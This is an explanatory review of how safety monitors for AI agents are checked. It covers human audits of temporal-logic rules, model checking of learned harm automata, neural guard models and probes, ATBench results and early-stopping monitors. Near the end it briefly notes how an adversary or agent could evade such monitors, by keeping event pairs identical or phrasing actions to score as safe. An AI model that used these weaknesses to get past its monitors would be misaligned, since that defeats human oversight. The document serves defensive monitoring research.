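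These averages understate what the students noticed. A single conceptual mistake, such as a missing reaction to the emergency stop button, often appeared as ten missing arrows, and a student who found one might not have listed the rest. Students found at least one defect in about 70% of cases.

One diagram had 14 states, 17 transitions and some nested states, and its only defect was a missing arrow. Of the 15 students who inspected it, 46% found the defect in the 15 minutes allowed. People would probably do better with the file agent's machine, because it has fewer arrows and its mistake is a visible arrow instead of an absent one. But the students could compare the diagram with a written specification, which is often unavailable when someone learns a rule from data.

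### Approving a whole rule

In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested 62 people on the hardest task. Participants saw a map for a game of capture the flag and a rule in signal temporal logic (STL) that limited how the blue team could move. They had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rule would win, some plan could obey it and still lose, or no plan could obey it. Each person judged 30 cases, and the average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

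Half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

The participants were biased towards approval. They approved valid rules more often than they rejected them, but they did the same with rules that allowed the blue team to lose. This bias is especially bad for a safety audit, which is meant to catch faulty rules. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. A reviewer who checked the file agent's faulty machine this way would try "ebd", see that it is harmless, and approve the machine.

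Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between rules shown as formulas, English text and decision trees, though they tended to prefer the text. Familiarity with formal methods was associated with somewhat better scores, but the 13 people who had it were highly confident in their answers whether they were right or wrong.

Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret specifications in temporal logic. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, but none tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors.

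A natural remedy is to make reviewers work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tried this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024), with 55 people and a similar game. Each participant had to judge ten rules as either valid or invalid. In two groups, participants had to draw three winning trajectories before calling a rule valid, or one losing trajectory before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any trajectory that broke the rule.

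| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No trajectories required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Trajectories without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Trajectories with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65%, and the groups did not differ significantly. The analysis included only about 15 people per group, so the study could easily have missed a ten-point gain. But even 67% accuracy would be too low for most safety audits.

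The trajectories help explain the mistakes. When a rule was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with trajectories that obeyed the rule. People could apply the rule to examples and still misjudge it as a whole. Similarly, a reviewer could test the file agent's faulty machine on "ebd", "brd" and "d", find all three permitted and harmless, and never think of "erd".

One participant used a more promising strategy, which was to imagine that the robot wanted to be caught and check whether the rule would stop it. For a harm automaton, this means looking for actions that the automaton permits but that destroy work.

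### Why 45% and 65% are not comparable

The higher score in Hurley and colleagues' study does not show that their participants were better at the task, because they chose between two possible answers rather than three. Random guessing would score 50% with two answers and 33% with three. If each participant either knew the answer or guessed evenly, a score of 65% in their study would mean knowing 30% of the answers, and 45% in the first study would mean knowing about 18%. This comparison is still rough, because people who tend to approve do not guess evenly.

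The scoring and materials differed too. In the first study, someone who correctly rejected a rule but gave the wrong reason received no credit. The second used longer formulas, with 43 to 97 symbols instead of 17 to 49, and its analysis excluded eight people who gave up.

The studies also disagree about the bias towards approval. Hurley and colleagues found that whether a rule was valid had no significant effect, but Siu and colleagues found a similar bias when they reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' trace data. In one of three rounds, correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones for traces that satisfied the formula but not for traces that broke it. It is therefore sensible to design audits as if the bias were real, though its size is uncertain.

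### No direct test of learned harm automata

None of these experiments had people audit a learned automaton. No known study, including any from 2025 and 2026, has done this for a harm automaton or a reward machine. In a study in *ReShap* (2026), 50 people inferred single actions of a decision tree that plays Ms. Pac-Man, which is closer to judging one trace than to approving a rule.

Other experiments compare types of diagram. Liebel and Tichy (2015), in *Comparing Comprehensibility of Modelling Languages for Specifying Behavioural Requirements*, found no significant difference in how well 22 students understood timed automata and sequence diagrams. Felderer and Herrmann (2018) found that activity diagrams, which resemble flow charts, were easier to understand than state machines but led to more mistakes when people used them to write tests. In *Design Support for Multitape Turing Machines*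 (2025), ten students rated state diagrams as useful. Such ratings are weak evidence, since Siu and colleagues' participants preferred a format that did not make them more accurate.

A machine as small as the file agent's is probably easier to check than the low scores for temporal logic suggest. Siu and colleagues' participants had to imagine movements on a map as well as understand a rule, while the file agent's auditor has eight arrows to check. A machine with 20 states and 30 events, however, has 570 arrows out of its safe states, and nobody knows how well people would check them.

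Researchers could easily test whether people can check a learned automaton. They could show reviewers correct and faulty automata of several sizes, ask each reviewer which ones they would install, and record how often the reviewers approve faulty ones.

### What software can check

People struggle to consider every permitted trace, but a program can do this exactly for finite automata. Suppose someone has written down the correct rule for the file agent. The program runs the written rule and the learned machine side by side and records the pair of states they are in:

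1. Both start in "saved".
2. After an edit, both are in "unsaved".
3. After a read, the written rule is still in "unsaved", but the learned machine is in "saved".
4. After a deletion, the written rule is in "harm", and the learned machine is in "saved".

The program explores pairs in this way, shortest traces first, and returns "erd" as soon as it finds a disagreement. There are nine pairs here, of which six can occur. Two machines with 20 states each have 400 pairs, so with 30 events the program needs at most 12,000 steps. If it finds no disagreement, the machines agree on every trace, however long. This is a simple form of *model checking*, in which a program proves that a model has a given property or finds a counterexample.

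An engineer who already had the full written rule would have little reason to learn one, but a partial rule is still useful. A designer may not know the whole rule but still be sure that reading a document can never make a deletion safer. A program can check this property directly. The faulty machine fails the check because it forbids "ed" but permits "erd".

Without a written rule, the program can still compare two learned machines, perhaps from different algorithms or different sets of records, by building a third automaton that accepts exactly the traces on which they disagree. For the correct and faulty machines, all nine such traces of four events include an edit, at least one read and then a deletion, with no backup in between. A reviewer therefore only has to decide whether deleting the document in that situation is harmful. (Roy and Huang's learner queries disagreements like this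 during learning.) The comparison cannot reveal a mistake that both machines share.

Software can also choose a few traces that test every arrow. In 1978 Tsun Chow described a general method for doing this. For the file agent, it is enough to judge nine traces:

- "ee", "er", "bd", "rd", "dd" and "ebd", which are safe
- "ed", "eed" and "erd", which are harmful

Most of these traces follow one arrow and then end with a deletion, because a deletion shows whether the arrow led to "saved" or "unsaved". The verdicts on "ee" and "er" confirm that no harm occurred before the deletion. If harm is permanent and the true rule has at most three states, these nine verdicts identify the rule with the same certainty as verdicts on all 341 traces of up to four events.

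This turns the audit into a series of single cases, which people seem to handle better. At the 7.4% error rate Booth and colleagues reported, a reviewer would misjudge at least one of nine traces about half the time. But a wrong verdict that contradicts a correct machine only leads to a second look. The reviewer would let the faulty machine through only by misjudging "erd" itself, which would happen in about one in 14 audits. These estimates are rough because the error rate comes from a different task.

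The approach becomes tiring for larger machines. A person judging one trace for each of 570 arrows would need about five hours, at 32.5 seconds per trace, and would get roughly 40 wrong. A script that replays the traces in a sandbox could settle most of them and leave only the disputed cases to a person.

How the software presents the cases may also matter. Siu and colleagues suggest showing people several specifications and asking which one is right, since people who see only one may tend to approve it. For the same reason, an audit tool could have the reviewer enter a verdict on "erd" before it shows the machine's.

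Hurley and colleagues propose that software look for edge cases, meaning behaviour that meets the written requirements but violates what people intended. For a rule with a numerical limit, it could generate trajectories that only just obey the rule. If the rule is "never delete more than 100 unsaved words", for example, the software could show a trajectory in which the agent deletes exactly 100 and ask whether that loss is acceptable.

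### What people still have to judge

Hurley and colleagues distinguish *verification*, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from *validation*, which checks whether those requirements are what people want. They quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's view that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in implementing them. If the written rule for the file agent, like the faulty machine, counted a read as a backup, model checking would correctly show that the machine matched the rule.

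A person therefore has to decide whether each disputed run is harmful. A program can find "erd" and confirm that the edit is gone, but it cannot determine whether the owner wanted to keep the edit. People also have to weigh harm against inconvenience. A machine that forbids every deletion passes any test that checks only whether it allows harmful runs, but it also stops the agent from tidying a folder.

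The exhaustive checks cover only the chosen events and depend on any limit assumed for the number of states. They cannot reveal that a backup went to the scratch disk, for example, so reviewers should also see some of the full trajectories behind the traces, including file names and destinations.

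## Learned automata and neural harm predictors compared

A harm automaton is easier to check than a neural network, but that matters little if the network detects far more harm. A *neural harm predictor* is a network that reads all or part of a trajectory and scores how likely the trajectory is to be harmful. It doesn't need an alphabet of events, so it can use details that a trace leaves out, such as file names and the wording of a request.

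### From recurrent networks to language-model judges

Low and Kumar's recurrent network shows the basic method. It estimates how likely each step of a run is to be safe, using the current state and action and a hidden vector, a list of numbers that summarises the steps so far. The product of these estimates, P, is the predicted probability that the whole run is safe. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss, where the loss is −log P for a run labelled safe and −log(1 − P) for a run labelled unsafe.

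Suppose the network gives each of the three steps in "erd" (edit, read, delete) a 97% chance of being safe. P is then 0.91, and since the run is labelled unsafe, the loss is 2.4. If training lowers the last probability to 5%, P and the loss both fall to 0.05. One low probability is enough to mark the whole run as unsafe, although the label does not identify the harmful step.

Low and Kumar define a run as safe only if every stretch within it is safe. This definition suits the file agent, because any run that contains "ed" loses an edit. It doesn't suit the rule that an assistant must confirm a customer's identity before looking up an order, because a lookup after an identity check follows the rule even though the lookup alone would break it.

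For language-model agents, engineers now usually start from a network that can already read. They can show a general model the whole trajectory and ask for a verdict, or train a smaller *guard model* to answer "safe" or "unsafe". A cheaper option is a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses numbers from inside a language model as it reads the trajectory. Jiao and Anderson (2026), in *Agent Safety From Within*, trained probes of the form

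P(unsafe) = σ(u · x + c),

where x is a list of numbers from one layer of the model, u and c are learned, and σ converts the result to a probability. The language model itself does not change, so training sets only a few thousand numbers.

They also compared pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions. In each pair, one trajectory lacked some information about the tool that the agent called, which made the call unsafe. Three guard models' verdicts picked out the unsafe trajectory no more often than chance. But a simple score computed from the guards' internal numbers ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly, so the guards contained information that their verdicts did not reflect.

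### Scores on ATBench

For *ATBench*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 synthetic agent trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, averaging nine turns. They generated safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios, and in some trajectories a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. Five people then reviewed the whole set, which led to five changes in the safe and unsafe labels.

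GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, had the highest F1 score of the models tested, 76.7%. A judge that called every trajectory unsafe would score 66.4%. GPT-5.4 caught 87.1% of the unsafe trajectories but also flagged about 40% of the safe ones. Guard models made for chat did far worse, and one, Qwen3-Guard, caught only 0.4% of the unsafe trajectories. Newer models may well do better.

The judges were much worse at explaining what went wrong. GPT-5.4 identified the source of the risk in 33.6% of the unsafe trajectories and the type of failure in 13.5%, compared with about 7% for random guessing among the 14 types. Unclear categories account for some of this, since human reviewers agreed on the type of failure only 67.3% of the time. Even so, the judges' explanations are not reliable enough to use as statements of the rule.

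Jiao and Anderson measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the unsafe and safe classes. GPT-5.4's results correspond to a macro-F1 of about 73%. A probe on a small language model scored 93.5% when its training data included other ATBench trajectories, but only 59.8% when it included none. Much of the higher score therefore seems to depend on patterns specific to ATBench, perhaps including the way its generator writes unsafe scenarios.

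Some of what models learn from such data transfers. Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 more trajectories from their generator, and its accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark of real agent records, rose from 81.0% to 87.6%. *BraveGuard* (2026) describes a guard that was trained only on runs of the agent software OpenClaw and scored 86.1% F1 on an earlier release of ATBench, whose 500 trajectories are on average less than half as long as the current ones.

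### What the automaton contributes to a prediction

Cho and colleagues also used ATBench, the only one of their twelve datasets with safety labels. They report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half. For example, if two unsafe runs score 0.9 and 0.4 and two safe runs score 0.6 and 0.1, the unsafe run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

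AUROC does not depend on how common harm is, so a monitor with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe runs follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.894. A threshold that flags 5% of safe runs then catches about 55% of unsafe ones. If one run in 1,000 is unsafe, the monitor raises about 90 false alarms for every unsafe run it catches.

Cho and colleagues' machines have one state per event plus a start state. Across the twelve datasets, they had between 7 and 43 states, while RPNI's machines had between 382 and 63,897. On ATBench, Cho and colleagues' machine had 15 states and RPNI's had 899. Building a machine took at most 110 milliseconds on the four datasets they timed.

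Their main result on ATBench is an AUROC of 0.894 on the held-out 20% of trajectories. Repeated tests within the other 80% averaged 0.864. Simpler predictors did much worse on the same benchmark.

| Information used | Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of events the machine could follow | none | about 0.50 |
| Event counts | logistic regression | 0.553 |
| Run length and variety of events | logistic regression | 0.555 |
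| The same, plus how safe and unsafe runs differ in their transitions | logistic regression | 0.703 |
| Per-state features and surprise scores | gradient boosting | 0.894 |

The per-state features include how often the run visited each state, how long the messages there were, and how often errors occurred. The surprise of a transition is −log₂ p, where p is its estimated probability, so a transition with an estimated probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Here it used 200 trees with up to eight endpoints each.

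A person can read the 15-state automaton, but the verdict comes from up to 1,600 endpoints in the trees. The automaton only groups the message lengths and error rates by event and does not produce them. The best result in the table used both more information and a stronger classifier, so it does not show how much each contributed.

The machine's per-state features also helped neural networks. Cho and colleagues trained three types of network on seven datasets, first with event counts, run length and variety, then with the per-state features instead. The per-state features did better in 20 of the 21 comparisons. The largest gain was on retail customer-service runs, where one network's AUROC rose from 0.698 to 0.789. The exception was a transformer on coding runs, whose AUROC fell from 0.779 to 0.751. ATBench was not among the seven datasets, and the networks never received both sets of features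 together. Part of the gain may come from the message lengths and error rates that the per-state features add. With logistic regression on the coding runs, the per-state features beat a fuller set of sequence features by only 0.813 to 0.793.

The automaton itself can't hold the file agent's rule, because it puts "er" and "br" in the same state, and the surprise scores cannot fully repair this. Consider these two runs:

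- "rerbrd" is safe, because the agent backs up its edit before deleting the document.
- "rbrerd" is harmful, because the agent makes the edit after the backup.

Both runs start with a read, visit every state equally often and contain the same pairs of neighbouring events: "re", "er", "rb", "br" and "rd". Their average surprise, highest surprise and visit counts are therefore identical. Only features that compare parts of a run or use details from the full trajectory could distinguish them. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could exploit this by keeping the pairs the same.

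A missing safety step, such as the file agent's backup, is also hard to detect with such a machine. When the researchers removed one event from a recorded run, the machine rejected 61% to 98% of the altered runs, depending on the dataset. It rejected at least 90% of runs with an extra event or with two neighbouring events swapped.

These results do not show how well a harm automaton would do on ATBench, because the researchers built their machines without using the safe and unsafe labels. Their alphabet would also limit such an automaton, because it has only 14 events for the 1,954 different tools in the trajectories, so many tools must share an event. The safe and unsafe versions of a scenario may therefore often have the same trace, and no automaton over those events could distinguish them.

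### Readable rules with limits on error

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents LeBet, a method that keeps the whole decision readable. It learns a set of rules for stopping an agent that is likely to fail its task. Each rule joins simple conditions with "and", and the monitor fires at a step if any rule is true. A language model proposed the kinds of condition, such as repeated actions and tool errors, and varying their thresholds and timing gave 5,356 conditions. A search program then looked for rules that fire often in failed runs and less often in successful ones.

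The monitor does not stop the agent the first time it fires. It starts with one unit of evidence and multiplies it at every step by

exp(λX) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ)),

where X is 1 if a rule fires and 0 otherwise. This is like betting against the claim that the monitor fires on no more than a share p of steps. In their experiment, p was 0.78 and λ about 0.328, so each firing multiplied the evidence by 1.066 and each step without one multiplied it by 0.768. The monitor stopped the agent when the evidence reached 100, which takes at least 73 steps.

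Chen and colleagues prove upper limits on the probabilities of stopping a run that would have succeeded and of missing one that fails. They assume that past and future runs of each kind are interchangeable, and that leaving one run out of the training data rarely changes the result much. In their example, the limit on false stops is 3% at one setting and 7% at a more sensitive one.

The limits are much weaker with little data, and the experiment had only 34 successful training runs. At 95% confidence, the first part of the limit on false stops is about 36% under the paper's simplified formula, even with perfect stability and an unlimited supply of interchangeable runs. The theorem therefore gives little information about how often this monitor makes mistakes.

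The monitor learned from 180 runs of a coding agent based on the small model Ministral 3 8B and was evaluated on another 120. It stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and 3 of the 22 successful ones, saving 34.46% of the tokens. The success rate was 21.59% among the runs that continued, compared with 18.33% for all 120. Stopping 32 runs at random would stop about six successful ones on average, so three is an improvement, but the numbers are small. The only baseline was an agent without early stopping, so a fixed step limit or a neural monitor might have done as well.

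The final monitor has seven rules and ten conditions. Some are easy to understand, such as one that requires at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps. Another fires when there have been fewer than 32 repeated failed actions and fewer than two repeated actions early in the run, and it's hard to see why that should predict failure. In one correctly stopped run and one wrongly stopped run, at least one rule was true at every step, so the evidence was identical until the monitor stopped both at step 73.

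With these settings, LeBet cannot prevent a harm like "ed", which takes two steps. It suits problems that persist, such as an agent repeatedly retrying the same failed edit.

### Extracting an automaton from a network

An engineer can also train a network first and then describe it with an automaton. In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav did this by using a recurrent network as the teacher for L\*. For a membership query, a program runs the network on the trace and returns the network's classification.

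Equivalence queries are harder to answer, because the network's hidden vector can take an enormous number of values. The program divides these values into a few regions and treats each region as a state, then compares the resulting rough automaton with the one L\* proposes. If the two disagree on a trace, the program runs the network on it. If the network's answer shows that L\* was wrong, L\* receives the trace as a counterexample. Otherwise the regions were too coarse, and the program splits one of them.

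The method can expose faults that ordinary tests miss. One network correctly classified every training and test example of simple email addresses, but extracting an automaton from it revealed strings that it misclassified. Later methods extract weighted automata, which output a number instead of accepting or rejecting a string. In 2024, researchers extended the approach to transformers, the type of network used in today's language models.

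The usual measure of success is *fidelity*, the share of traces on which the automaton and the network agree. An automaton with high fidelity can still be wrong about harm. Suppose the training data never included an edit after a backup, and the network learned the rule "never delete before the first backup". L\* could extract that rule with 100% fidelity, but the automaton would still permit "bed" (backup, edit, delete). More generally, if the network is wrong on 5% of traces and the automaton disagrees with it on 1%, the automaton is wrong on between 4% and 6%.

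Extraction can remove some of a network's mistakes. In Ye and colleagues' experiments with noisy teachers, L\* filtered out rare random errors but reproduced a consistent distortion of the rule. A consistent error in the network is therefore likely to carry over into the automaton. It is easier to find there, because a program can compare the automaton with the parts of the rule the designer already knows.

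L\* is also harder to apply to guards that read whole trajectories, because it queries traces such as "erd", while these guards need a full transcript with a request, file names and tool outputs. Someone has to write a transcript for each trace, and the guard's verdict may change with the wording. The extracted automaton therefore describes the guard's behaviour only on transcripts written in the style used for the queries.

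### Accuracy and data

No known experiment has trained a harm automaton and a neural predictor on the same labelled runs and compared how many harms each misses at the same rate of false alarms. The nearest comparison is on ATBench, where boosted trees that use an automaton's features reached an AUROC of 0.894. That corresponds to about 81% accuracy at the best threshold, if the scores again follow bell curves of equal width. The probe trained partly on ATBench scored 93.5% macro-F1, but on a different test set.

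A fair test would include pairs of runs whose traces differ only in order, such as "ebd" and "bed", and pairs with the same trace, such as a run that backs up to the owner's disk and one that backs up to the scratch disk. A correct harm automaton would classify every pair of the first kind correctly but could not separate the second kind. A network that reads file paths might do well on the second kind, but it is an open question how well it would handle the first.

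The amounts of data are equally hard to compare. Jiao and Anderson's probes used about 5,700 labelled trajectories on average, on top of the language model's earlier training. Low and Kumar's network was trained from scratch on about 400,000 per task. The file agent's three-state machine needs at most 236 harmful and 236 safe runs, plus separate tests of the labelling function. A small automaton needs less data mainly because people have already decided which events matter.

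### New situations and repairs

A correct harm automaton handles new sequences of familiar events without further training. If the file agent makes 50 edits in a row for the first time, the automaton stays in "unsaved" and still forbids the deletion. But it gives no protection against a new kind of event, such as a command that moves a document to a folder the system empties each night. A neural predictor might recognise the danger from the command's description, but the probe's drop to 59.8% on an unfamiliar benchmark suggests this may be unreliable.

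Predictors that use an automaton's features also lose accuracy in new settings. Cho and colleagues trained failure predictors on one language model's customer-service runs and tested them on another's. The average AUROC was 0.786, compared with 0.877 when training and test runs came from the same model.

The automaton's clearest advantage is in repairs. If it wrongly treats a read as a backup, an engineer can redirect one arrow. A program can then compare the old and new automata and describe every trace whose verdict has changed. Ma and colleagues' AutoSpec automates similar edits to readable rules. To repair a neural predictor, the engineer adds corrected examples and retrains it, which may also change verdicts on unrelated runs. Tests on a random sample of runs can show that such changes are uncommon, but they could easily miss a rare and serious one.

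An engineer can instead give a language-model judge the corrected rule in words. *UniGuard* (2026) describes PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark in which a model judges each trajectory against an accompanying written policy. Changing a sentence is even easier than changing an arrow in an automaton, but the engineer still has to test whether the judge applies the new sentence correctly.

Changing the automaton may only hide a fault in the labelling function. For example, if the function misses backups made by a synchronisation service, the automaton may raise false alarms about deletions. An engineer could stop these by allowing deletion after any edit, but the automaton would then also permit deletions that destroy work.

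### What an auditor can establish

An auditor can use model checking to prove statements about every possible trace of a harm automaton, provided the labelling function reports events correctly. This kind of audit depends more on software than on the automaton's readability, since people often approve faulty formal rules.

An auditor can also calculate that LeBet's monitor never stops a run before step 73 and never stops one in which the rules have fired on at most 78% of steps at every check. However, the auditor can only estimate statistically whether a stopped run would have failed. Similarly, an auditor can prove which events may follow each other in the automaton of Cho and colleagues' predictor, but needs test runs to find out how often its trees are right.

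The evidence for a large neural predictor comes mostly from tests. If the predictor catches all of 299 harmful runs drawn at random from a source, an auditor can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of harmful runs from that source. The result doesn't extend to an agent with new tools, or to one that has learned to phrase its actions so that the predictor scores them as safe.
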